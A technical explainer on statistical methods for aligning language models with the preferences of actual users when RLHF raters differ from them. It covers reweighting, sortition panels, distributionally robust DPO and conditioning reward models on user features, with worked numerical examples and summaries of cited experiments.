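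A developer can recover the average difference in reward exactly if they know every type of user and get one of each to judge every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person chooses x over y are e^Δ, where Δ is that person's difference in reward. If the people judge independently, the odds that they all choose x rather than all choose y are the product of their individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of their differences. Dividing the logarithm of those odds by the number of types gives the average difference. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a training loss that uses only the pairs on which every type agrees.

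Keeping only the comparisons on which all types of rater agree wastes most of the data. In the summary example, the three types agree on long versus medium only 9% of the time, so 1,000 usable records would take about 32,000 individual judgments. They agree on short versus long less than 2% of the time. Ten types, all indifferent between two answers, would agree 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss that trains the language model directly can use the disagreements and still guarantee finding the best policy.

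They also tested the loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred different text lengths. The reward model's rankings agreed with the true average reward in 93.9% of cases, up from 89.6% with ordinary training, and the directly trained language model's agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation kept drawing new judgments on each pair until all three types agreed, so it didn't throw any pairs away. Getting the same improvement with real raters would have been far more expensive.

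A developer can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and using the averages to relabel the comparisons. This method also uses the disagreements, and each comparison needs only one rater of known type. However, the developer has to train and store several reward models, and must know the types and how common each one is among users. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical work in which the types don't need to be known in advance. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out which types exist and in what proportions.

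## Can reweighting the feedback correct the gap?

In the two-group example, 62% of raters choose the detailed answer and only 46% of users do, because group A makes up 80% of the raters but 40% of the users. A developer who knows these percentages can correct the result without collecting more feedback. Each comparison from group A counts 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 times, and each comparison from group B counts 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times. The weighted share choosing the detailed answer is

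0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.46

which is exactly the users' share. A pooled reward model trained with these weights ranks the short answer first, as it would have done if users had supplied the comparisons.

### Where the weights come from

Survey researchers call this post-stratification. They divide a sample into groups and weight each group so that its share of the sample equals its share of the target population. It is a simple form of importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each comparison by q(h) / p(h), where h is the kind of person who made the comparison and p and q are that kind's shares of raters and users. Averaged over raters, the weighted loss is

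Σ p(h) × [q(h) / p(h)] × ℓ(h) = Σ q(h) × ℓ(h) = L_Q

The shares p(h) cancel, so the developer minimises the users' expected loss even though raters made every choice. Ackermann and colleagues use the same cancellation to correct for changes in the model's answers. Here the weights have to come from counts of raters and users.

The developer also has to decide who counts as the target. Liu and colleagues consider this the central statistical challenge of varied feedback, ahead of fitting a richer model. Suppose that each user in group A sends three times as many messages as each user in group B, so that group A sends two thirds of all messages. Weighting by messages instead of by people raises the share choosing the detailed answer from 46% to 57%, so the comparisons now favour it over the short answer. The developer can switch between these targets by changing the weights, without collecting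 new feedback.

### The cost in precision

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few people now carry much of the total. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 10,000 raters who each supply one comparison, the effective sample size is 10,000² / (8,000 × 0.25 + 2,000 × 9) = 5,000, so the weighted sample is about as precise as 5,000 unweighted comparisons. Unlike the effective sample sizes that Bradley and colleagues calculated for surveys, this figure measures only the loss of precision and assumes that the weights have removed the bias.

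Weighting is worthwhile here even though it effectively halves the sample. The unweighted share is off by 16 percentage points however many raters there are, so the weighted share is more accurate on average with as few as ten raters. If the two groups differed so little that the gap was only one point, the developer would need about 2,500 raters before weighting improved accuracy, and smaller samples would be better left unweighted.

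The loss grows quickly when a group is rare among raters. If group B supplied 1% of the raters instead of 20%, each of its comparisons would need a weight of 60, and the effective sample size of 10,000 comparisons would fall below 300. Developers can cap large weights to reduce the loss, but a cap brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 10, the effective sample size rises to about 2,150 and the estimated share is 62%. That estimate is closer to the users' 46% than the unweighted 70% is, but it still ranks the wrong answer first.

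### When the weights give the wrong answer

Post-stratification recovers the users' share only if the raters in each group prefer what the users in that group prefer. Suppose group B's raters choose the detailed answer 60% of the time, while group B's users still choose it 30% of the time. The weighted share is then

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

The unweighted share would be 68%, so weighting moves the estimate in the right direction but leaves it 18 points too high. Weighting can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. If group B's raters chose the detailed answer 90% of the time, weighting would raise the share from 74% to 82%, and the developer couldn't tell from the raters' data that the estimate had become less accurate.

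The older people who join online panels could easily be unusually comfortable with computers. If so, giving their feedback more weight would increase the influence of their tastes, but they still wouldn't be typical of older people.

Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that the feedback covers every kind of user and the prompts they bring. If group B had no raters, its weight would be 0.6 / 0, which is undefined, and reweighting group A's choices could not reveal what group B wants. Overlap also fails when a group has raters but they never ask about some topics that its users do, such as tax.

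Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. Narrower groups make it more plausible that raters and users within a group want the same things, since a 60-year-old nurse in Manila probably has more in common with other such nurses than with people over 55 in general. But seven characteristics with four categories each define 16,384 groups, and most of them will contain no raters. Developers can instead match the total for each characteristic separately. This needs only the kind of figures that OpenAI publishes about age and gender, but a sample can have the right shares of women and older people and still include hardly any older women.

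### A simulation with offensive tweets

Some of the clearest evidence on weighting comes from a simulation that did not involve RLHF. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect offensive language and hate speech in tweets. They started from 3,000 tweets with at least a dozen human judgments each and simulated a population in which half the people are strict and half are lenient. If 40% of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, for example, a strict person might do so with probability 0.6 and a lenient one with probability 0.2. This example shifts the probability by 20 percentage points in each direction, and the researchers tested shifts from 5 to 30 points.

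A representative dataset had six strict and six lenient judgments for each tweet. Deleting three strict judgments left twice as many lenient judgments as strict ones. Post-stratification gives weights of 0.75 for lenient judgments and 1.5 for strict ones. Because the strict weight is twice the lenient one, the researchers copied each remaining strict judgment once. Copying restores the balance but not the lost information, so by the formula above, the resulting twelve judgments are only as informative as about eight equally weighted ones.

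For offensive language, the correction improved calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities matched the share of people who had called each tweet offensive. Classifiers trained on the unbalanced data became less well calibrated as the two types of people disagreed more, while those trained on the copied data stayed close to those trained on representative data. Accuracy, which Eckman and colleagues measured with the F1 score, barely differed between the datasets, because a yes-or-no verdict changes only when a share crosses the threshold and most shares are too far from it. Calibration still matters in RLHF because reinforcement learning uses the size of a reward difference as well as its sign.

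The results for hate speech were unclear. People applied that label in only 16.7% of cases, and the corrected classifiers did about as well as the uncorrected ones. For moderate shifts, even the unbalanced datasets gave better calibration than the representative one, which suggests the measure was unstable. When the researchers kept only the tweets that divided people most evenly, the correction appeared to help with both labels.

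This simulation was designed to meet the requirement that is hardest to meet in practice. Whether someone was strict or lenient explained the whole difference between the groups, the researchers knew everyone's type, and strict people in the sample behaved exactly like strict people in the population. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only when the characteristics used for weighting are related to the judgments, and that it is hard to know in advance which ones are. Weighting by an unrelated characteristic, such as handedness, would make the estimates less precise without reducing bias.

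### Choosing raters by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied the idea to language models. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as for a citizens' assembly, with quotas to make the group resemble the public. The researchers drew panels from the participants in PRISM, the dataset of conversations with many models, and set quotas from US population figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Among the lotteries that satisfy the quotas, their algorithm picks the one that gives the person least likely to be selected the highest possible chance, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on.

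They used the lottery either to draw a single panel and train only on its members' comparisons, or to keep everyone's comparisons and weight each person by their probability of being drawn.

The second method weights raters by their probability of selection, whereas survey researchers usually weight people by the inverse of that probability. In a survey, the probability is that of being selected from the population into the sample, so people with a low probability belong to underrepresented groups. Here it is the probability of being selected from an unbalanced pool onto a balanced panel, which is higher for raters from underrepresented groups. Suppose the pool contains 800 raters from group A and 200 from group B, and a panel of 100 must have 40 from A and 60 from B. Each rater in group A has a 5% chance of selection, and each rater in group B has a 30% chance. These chances have the same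 1 to 6 ratio as the weights of 0.5 and 3. Inverse weights would give group A 96% of the total influence and make the imbalance worse.

The proof takes one line. If Lᵢ is the average loss on rater i's comparisons, πᵢ is that rater's chance of selection and k is the size of the panel, then the expected loss over all possible panels is

E[(1/k) × Σ Lᵢ over the panel] = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ over the whole pool

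because each rater appears in a fraction πᵢ of the panels. Training on the weighted pool therefore has the same target as training on a randomly drawn panel, but it uses all the data.

To see whether this changed a model's behaviour, the researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They tested the models against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers. The score in the table is the average number of rival models, out of four, that an 8-billion-parameter model outranked. All the trained models received the same number of updates, so the number of times training used each pair follows from the sizes of the datasets.

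| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Average uses of each pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings models closer to the public's values. In the comparison that best isolates weighting, between the two models trained on everyone's feedback, the weighted model won 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). This small gain may not come entirely from the demographic weights, because the weighted version also counted each rater equally, regardless of how many comparisons they supplied. The gain was even smaller in the smaller models.

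The panel's much larger lead is harder to interpret. The proof shows that the panel and the weighted pool estimate the same average, so representativeness can't explain why the panel did so much better. The panel could have done well by chance, since the researchers trained on only one. Its pairs also came up about 20 times each during training, compared with twice for the full dataset, and the whole ranking in the table matches the order of how often each dataset's pairs were repeated. The researchers noticed that the smaller datasets had changed the models more. They retrained the panel and US-sample models for fewer steps, and the ranking stayed the same, but by the same calculation the panel's pairs still came up about 12 times each and the US sample's about 7.

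Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, with 27 in the United Kingdom and the rest in other countries. A retired Protestant woman in Britain could fill a quota place meant for an American one, on the assumption that the two prefer the same answers. The panel nevertheless outscored PRISM's American sample on rules that Americans had written. Because of the difference in repetition, this is only weak evidence that nationality mattered little for these rules once the seven characteristics matched. People in many countries may also agree with the general principles in a constitution while differing about tone or local politics.

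### Training for an unknown population

All of these weights depend on knowing who the users are. A company about to release its first product doesn't, and an established one may expect its users to change. Distributionally robust training addresses this by preparing for a range of populations. The developer chooses a distance D between distributions and a radius ρ, and then looks for the reward model r that solves

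minimise over r: the largest L_P′(r) among all populations P′ with D(P′, P) ≤ ρ

In other words, the developer minimises the loss for the worst population within a set distance of the raters.

In the two-group example, let D be the total variation distance and ρ be 0.4, the true distance between raters and users. Group B's share could then be anywhere from zero to 60%, and the share of users choosing the detailed answer could be anywhere from 46% to 70%. A reward model minimizes its worst-case loss by scoring both answers equally, which gives a loss of 0.69 for every possible population. Ordinary training has a loss of 0.66 if the users turn out to resemble the raters and 0.74 if they are the users of the example. Robust training's loss is therefore 0.03 higher in the first case and 0.05 lower in the second.

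Robust training does not detect that users prefer the short answer. If the reward model favoured the short answer, the worst population would consist entirely of group A, 70% of whom want the detailed one. In a single comparison like this, robust training can reduce the raters' preference to zero but can't reverse it. With a radius of 0.2, the predicted share preferring the detailed answer would be 54%, and the trained model would still write that answer more often. Post-stratification ranks the answers correctly because it uses information about the users that robust training lacks.

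A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to, but not how common the groups are among users, can limit the search to changes in the mixture of groups. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) introduced this approach for language models. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as adding up the groups' separate losses and training against the least favourable weighting of them. In the two-group example, this again leads to equal scores, which lower group B's loss from 0.82 to 0.69 and raise group A's from 0.62 to 0.69. However, a group whose members choose at random has a loss of at least 0.69 under any reward model, so training may keep increasing that group's weight without ever helping it.

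### Two robust versions of DPO

Xu and colleagues do not need to know the groups. Their Kullback-Leibler version of DPO recalculates the weights throughout training and gives each comparison a weight proportional to

e^(loss / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. If two comparisons have losses of 0.31 and 1.31 and τ is 1, the second counts 2.7 times as much as the first. Comparisons that the current model predicts badly thus gain influence. They may come from an underrepresented group, but they may equally come from someone who clicked the wrong button, and the formula treats both alike. Because it only reweights existing comparisons, this version can't prepare for users whose kind is missing from the data.

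The Wasserstein version measures distance by how far the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it also covers comparisons that resemble the collected ones but are not among them. Xu and colleagues approximate this version by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is larger when small changes in the data would change the loss a lot.

They tested both versions on preferences that came from reward models instead of people. In one experiment, they trained a small model on preferences for fearful text and then evaluated it as the preferences moved towards angry text. Ordinary DPO did best near the training preferences and kept getting worse as they changed, while the robust versions held steady. In another, they trained Llama models on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored them on five measures, three of which they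 hadn't used in training. The robust versions scored higher on all five.

In theory, these guarantees require more data. The proven limit on the robust versions' error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while the limit for ordinary DPO shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust versions, rather than four times as many. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove this difference.

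### Separating the kinds of shift

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets separate radii for the mixture of groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences within each group. Unlike a single radius around the whole distribution, these can reflect a developer's knowledge that, say, the mix of users will change a lot but their prompts hardly at all. The radius for preferences allows for disagreement between a group's raters and its users. Each training step slightly alters the numerical representations of the prompts to increase the loss, gives more weight to groups with high losses, and then updates the model.

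To allow for different preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the choices on any pair could be reversed. This adds a penalty of ρ times the difference in reward whenever the model favours the recorded choice. The best difference is then

ln((1 − ρ) / ρ) for ρ below one half, and 0 otherwise

At a ρ of 0.05 this is 2.9, so the model never gains by predicting a choice with more than 95% confidence. Again, the method makes the model less certain but does not reverse its preference.

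Jian and Yang tested this on the same kind of emotional text as Xu and colleagues. They changed the mixture of six groups from very uneven to equal, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the preferences from mostly fear to mostly anger. The table gives the percentage of choices that a small Qwen model predicted correctly.

| | No shift | Group mixture | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
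|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Group weighting only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| All three levels | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

The combined method did best throughout, beating ordinary DPO by two to three points whenever something had shifted. These results are encouraging for small models in an artificial setting, but they are weak evidence about raters and users. The six groups are clusters of similar texts, not people, and the change in preferences was mild, since a model trained on the old preferences still predicted 83% of the new choices. The older robust method did not help reliably. When Jian and Yang repeated the experiment with a Llama model, Wasserstein DPO had a lower average accuracy than ordinary DPO in all five settings.

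### The price when nothing has shifted

With no shift, Wasserstein DPO cost the Qwen model two percentage points of accuracy. Larger losses appear elsewhere. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, blame them on the range of populations that such methods prepare for, which can include very unlikely prompts and answers. Their own method keeps the prompts and answers fixed and varies only the share of people preferring each answer. If the recorded share is q, the worst case is

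q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

with the sign that hurts the model more. For a radius of 0.1, a recorded share of 90% could really be as low as 81%, and one of 62% as low as 47%. The method therefore tempers strong preferences a little and cancels weak ones. It needs several votes on each pair, or an AI judge's estimate of the share. With a single vote, q is 0 or 1, the square root is zero, and the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

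Even this narrower protection reduced performance on clean data in one test, in which models wrote scoring rules for deciding which mothers a health programme should telephone. An AI judge preferred the ordinary DPO model's rules to those in the training data 55.0% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the method of Kim and colleagues and 40.0% for an older robust method. With randomly reversed preferences mixed in at a rate of 30%, the figures were 45.0% for ordinary DPO, 63.9% for Kim and colleagues' method and 54.8% for the older one. However, random reversals weaken a majority without replacing it with a different one, so this is evidence of protection against careless raters more than against unrepresentative ones.

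A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the radius, the largest shift in total variation distance that it is trained to withstand. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained reward models at several radii and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The ordinary reward model scored 72.3%. A radius of 0.2 gave 72.9%, which is within the margin of error, 0.4 gave 61.0%, and 1.0 gave 46.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This collapse is unsurprising because, in each small batch of comparisons, the method moves a fraction of the total weight equal to the radius onto the comparison with the highest loss. At a radius of 1, the model learns from only the worst-predicted comparison in each batch, and many of those are probably mistakes.

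Robust training did not always reduce accuracy on unshifted data. When Mandal and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO, accuracy on fresh data from the training source rose from 60.9% to 64.5%. Because that source had not shifted, preparing for a different population can't explain the improvement. The uneven weights may have made training more effective, and similar side effects could explain some of the gains that other robust methods show on shifted data.

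Developers have no good way to choose the radius from the raters' data alone, because the right radius depends on how much the users differ from the raters. Jian and Yang picked their settings by accuracy on data without any shift, which tends to favour weak protection. Post-stratification also needs information about the users, but a count of users by group is enough if raters and users within each group agree.

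## When can conditioning on user features correct the gap in principle?

Reweighting still gives everyone the same answer. In the two-group example, group A makes up 40% of users and group B 60%. A pooled reward model trained on the raters' unweighted choices favours the detailed answer, which satisfies 46% of users. Correct weights switch everyone to the short answer, which satisfies 54%, and no single answer can do better. A model that knows each user's group can give the detailed answer to group A and the short one to group B. The share of users who get the answer they prefer is then

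0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.70

Conditioning a reward model on user features, as well as the prompt and the answer, makes it possible to correct the gap. User features are anything known about a person that a model can use, such as age, stated wishes or past choices.

### The gain from choosing after seeing the user

Barreto and colleagues explain the advantage with a game. A player picks one of two answers, then meets a randomly chosen user, and scores a point if that user prefers the chosen answer. Let z be the chance that a particular user prefers the first answer. The player's best strategy is always to pick the answer with the higher average support. If the player meets the user before picking, the best strategy is to pick whichever answer that user is more likely to prefer. The average score can't fall:

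average of max(z, 1 − z) ≥ max(average z, 1 − average z)

The inequality holds because a player who sees the user can always ignore what they see. Since max(z, 1 − z) equals ½ + |z − ½|, the gain is

average of |z − ½| − |average z − ½|

If we treat everyone in a group as having the same z, the gain for the users in the example is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. The gain is zero if everyone leans the same way, even if some lean much further than others. If 90% of group A and 55% of group B preferred the detailed answer, both groups should get it, so knowing a user's group would not change the decision.

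The 70% limit applies to a model that knows only a user's group. More information about group A's members won't help if their choices reflect a mild preference they all share. But if the members are firmly split, a model that could tell the two sides apart would satisfy all of them.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate the gain from personalization using about 128,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare two unnamed models' answers to their own prompts. They fitted a statistical model of how much people value accuracy, length, formatting and other qualities, and let these tastes vary between people. They then used it to simulate a service that generates answers from ten language models and chooses which one to show. Their baseline was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for everyone, so a win rate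 of 50% would mean no improvement. The predicted win rate was 54% when the service chose by the prompt alone, 55% when it gave each user the one model that suited them best, and 65% when it chose by both the prompt and the user.

These predictions assume that the service knows each user's tastes exactly, so 65% is closer to an upper limit than to an expected result. The statistical model also assumes that people's tastes are unrelated to the prompts they write.

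### Why the mix of users can stop mattering

Conditioning has a second advantage, which bears directly on the population gap. Let r_h be the reward function that the model uses for people of kind h. Its expected loss on the raters is

L_P(r) = Σ p(h) × ℓ_h(r_h)

where p(h) is the share of raters who are of kind h, and ℓ_h is the expected loss on such a person's choices. If the model is flexible enough to set each r_h independently, it minimises the total by minimising each ℓ_h separately. The shares p(h) affect how much each kind contributes to the total but not which r_h is best. Replacing p(h) with the users' shares q(h) gives L_Q, and the same reward functions minimise it.

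In the two-group example, the conditioned model learns a reward for the detailed answer that is 0.85 higher than the other answer's for group A and 0.85 lower for group B. These values are the same whether group B supplies 20% or 60% of the raters. The developer doesn't need to know how common each group is among users, and the model stays correct if the mixture changes after release. Post-stratification would need new weights after such a change, and robust training would need a guess in advance about how far the mixture might move.

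Like reweighting, conditioning on user features works only if raters and users with the same features have the same preferences and the raters include every kind of user. The reward model must also be able to represent those preferences, so the features must be able to change how it ranks answers. A model that only added the same bonus to every answer for members of group A would predict the same choices as a pooled model, because the bonus cancels in the reward differences that the Bradley-Terry model uses.

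Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that under such conditions ordinary unweighted training is the best possible method, up to a constant factor. Their result covers logistic regression, which is what the Bradley-Terry model becomes when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a given model and confidence level, their limit on the excess loss is proportional to

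Tr(I_Q × I_P⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of comparisons. The matrices I_P and I_Q, called Fisher information, measure how much a comparison from each population reveals about the model's parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of their product.

If the model has one parameter for each of the two groups, the trace is 0.4/0.8 + 0.6/0.2 = 3.5. It would be 2 if raters and users had the same mixture. By this measure, 10,000 comparisons from the mismatched raters are as informative as about 5,700 from a matching sample. If group B supplied only 1% of the raters, the equivalent would be about 330. Conditioning removes the bias caused by the mismatched mixture, but it doesn't make up for having too little data from a rare group.

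Adding weights would change nothing in this model, because every comparison within a group would get the same weight. Weights can make estimates less precise when the groups share parameters. If both groups had the same taste, an unweighted model would use all 10,000 comparisons to estimate it, while the weights of 0.5 and 3 would make the estimate only as precise as one from 5,000 unweighted comparisons.

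### When weights are still needed

If the model can't represent people's preferences exactly, its best approximation depends on who the users are. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that with large samples, the best weights in this case are the ratios of the population's density to the sample's. If the model's form is correct, it is best to leave the data unweighted. With moderate samples, the best weights lie between these ratios and equal weights.

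*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) uses a straight line fitted to a curve as an example of a model with the wrong form. A model that conditions on user features can also have the wrong form. Suppose that middle-aged people prefer the detailed answer while young and old people prefer the short one, but the model's reward difference can only rise or fall steadily with age. The last two columns give each model's predicted share of people who prefer the detailed answer.

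| | Share of raters | Share of users | Prefer the detailed answer | Unweighted prediction | Weighted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 45% | 10% | 30% | 38% | 68% |
| Middle-aged | 45% | 45% | 70% | 53% | 53% |
| Old | 10% | 45% | 30% | 68% | 38% |

The unweighted model fits the many young raters and mispredicts what old people prefer. The weighted model fits old people and mispredicts what young people prefer, which affects far fewer users. If each age group gets the answer the model predicts it will prefer, 52% of users are satisfied without weights and 66% with them. A model with a separate parameter for each age group would satisfy 70% without weights.

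Ge and colleagues argue that the assumption of a correct form is approximately true in modern practice because large neural networks can represent far more than a straight line. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity makes models less sensitive to shift. But they prove, for a family of methods ranging from simple to very flexible, that importance weights can still matter whenever the truth lies outside what the model can represent. They cite an experiment in which these weights affected a neural network's classifications only early in training, so weighting may also have less effect in models where it is less necessary.

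Conditioning on a coarse feature still pools the people within each group, so the model averages over any disagreement among them.

### When raters and users with the same features differ

Conditioning fails in the same case as post-stratification, where group B's raters choose the detailed answer 60% of the time but its users choose it 30% of the time. The conditioned model learns that both groups prefer the detailed answer and gives it to everyone. The share of satisfied users falls back to 46%, the same as with the mismatched pooled model.

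Better features can sometimes remove the discrepancy. Suppose that in group B, people who are comfortable with computers choose the detailed answer 70% of the time and the others choose it 20% of the time. If 80% of group B's raters are comfortable with computers but only 20% of its users are, then 60% of the raters' choices and 30% of the users' choices will be for the detailed answer. A model that conditions on both group and comfort with computers would learn the right preferences for each kind of person, and would satisfy 75% of users overall.

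Other discrepancies come from the act of rating. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain shifts raters' judgments. If only some raters are under strain, a developer could in principle record strain as a feature and have the model predict what unstrained people prefer. That doesn't work for conditions that all raters share and no user does, such as being paid to follow written instructions. The feedback then contains no judgments made without those conditions, so the model can't learn their effect from it.

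### Features the model doesn't have

A feature is useful only if the model has it when the user arrives. For users whose features are missing, the mix of users still matters. Suppose the model knows the group of half the users in each group and gives the rest a default answer. If the default follows the raters' overall preference, the rest get the detailed answer, and 58% of all users are satisfied. Making the short answer the default would raise this to 62%, but to choose it the developer has to know that most users belong to group B.

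The model could guess the group instead. If it guesses correctly with probability a in both groups, it satisfies a share 0.3 + 0.4a of users. This beats giving everyone the short answer only if more than 60% of guesses are correct. A user's past choices may be a better guide to their tastes than guesses about demographics. In a simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, learning a user's tastes from 40 comparisons achieved 58% of the extra benefit of knowing those tastes exactly.

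Features must also predict what people prefer, and the obvious ones may predict it poorly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1,396 participants in the PRISM dataset who had reported, before their conversations, how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text.

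People's concrete requests were more informative. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for shorter answers in written comments, including comments on earlier conversations, and for more in the ratings of people who had asked for longer ones. But no kind of personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by more than 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

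Chen and colleagues also found stable differences in how much people valued several concrete features, especially length, so the small gain doesn't mean that everyone wants the same thing. The median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate these differences well. The small gain is compatible with the larger one that Fradkin and colleagues predict, because they assume the service already has accurate information about the tastes that Chen and colleagues had trouble estimating.

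### People who write their own prompts

Even an accurate and informative feature can fail to correct the gap if it is strongly correlated with the prompts. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat preference learning as a problem of cause and effect, in which a prompt and its two answers are the treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the person's choice is the outcome. A developer wants to know what a person would choose for any prompt and any pair of answers, but sees that person's choices for only a few.

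A randomised trial ensures that who gets a treatment is unrelated to how they would respond to it. Preference data lack this independence when people judge answers to their own prompts, because the same trait (a confounder) can influence both the prompt and the choice.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more questions about niche topics and also prefer highly technical answers. A pooled reward model trained on their choices learns to reward technical answers to niche medical questions. This works as long as experts ask those questions, because the prompt then indicates who is asking. But a patient who asks the same question will get an answer meant for an expert.

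Conditioning on expertise can correct the mistake, but only under two assumptions. Among people with the same features, whatever else shapes their preferences must be unrelated to the prompts they write. The feedback must also cover every combination of person and prompt type. If no patient among the raters asked a niche question, the feedback contains no evidence of what patients want in reply to one, even if the model is given the information that a user is a patient.

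Some evidence suggests that prompts and preferences are linked in real conversations. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed more than 7,500 conversations between people and language models and found that people who wrote more toxic prompts also rated toxic answers higher. Some people may like toxic language, or a toxic answer may seem more fitting to anyone after a toxic prompt. A developer would need to know which, because the first explanation calls for conditioning on the person and the second on the prompt. The same ambiguity affects the estimates of Fradkin and colleagues, since Arena's users write their own prompts. Part of the apparent effect of a prompt may come from the tastes of the people who tend to write it.

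Confounding can do harm mainly when users bring combinations of user type and prompt that the raters did not. If users of each type bring the same prompts as raters of that type, such combinations rarely come up.

### An experiment with missing combinations

Anthropic's early feedback data illustrate the problem. Raters judged answers to requests for help on helpfulness, and answers to attempts to provoke bad behaviour on harmlessness. The original data therefore have no labels for which answer to a harmful request is more helpful, or which answer to an ordinary request is more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues filled these gaps with synthetic labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later used the enlarged dataset to vary how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt.

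They call this share ρ. At ρ = 1 the aim always matches the prompt, as in the original data, so there is no overlap between the two aims. At ρ = 0.5 the two are unrelated. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ from 0.5 to 1, and gave the models the rater's aim but not the type of prompt. All three reward models started from the numerical representations that Llama 3 8B computes for each prompt and answer:

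- the Base model adds the aim to this representation and passes both through one network;
- the Multihead model passes the text through a shared network, then uses a separate output for each aim;
- the Adversarial model also trains another network to guess the aim from the shared representation, and trains the representation to make that guess fail.

The adversarial training is meant to remove information about the prompt type that the model could mistake for a reason to prefer an answer. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly. "Matched" means the aim fits the prompt type.

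| ρ | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

Without overlap, every model scored below 55% on the mismatched combinations, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, even though each was given the rater's aim. The better designs helped only when the training data included some mismatched examples. At ρ = 1, the Adversarial model was the worst of the three on mismatched combinations and the best on matched ones. A developer who tested it only on more data like its training data would see a score of 68.4% and no sign of the failure.

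A small amount of overlap gave the Adversarial model about half of the improvement it achieved when the aim and the prompt were unrelated. With 10% mismatched examples, its accuracy on mismatched combinations rose from 53.5% to 58.9%, and its accuracy on matched combinations didn't fall.

The experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly but gives only a rough indication of its size. The mismatched labels are synthetic and may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to overlap, since the Adversarial model did 2.6 points worse on them even at ρ = 0.5, though the difference was 14.9 points at ρ = 1. Developers would also rarely have information about a rater's aim as precise as these models were given.

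Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider randomly assigned prompts the gold standard, because random assignment breaks the link between the rater and the prompt. But a rater who judges answers to a stranger's prompt has to guess what the stranger wanted. The 10% result suggests a compromise in which raters judge answers mostly to their own prompts, plus a random selection of other people's.

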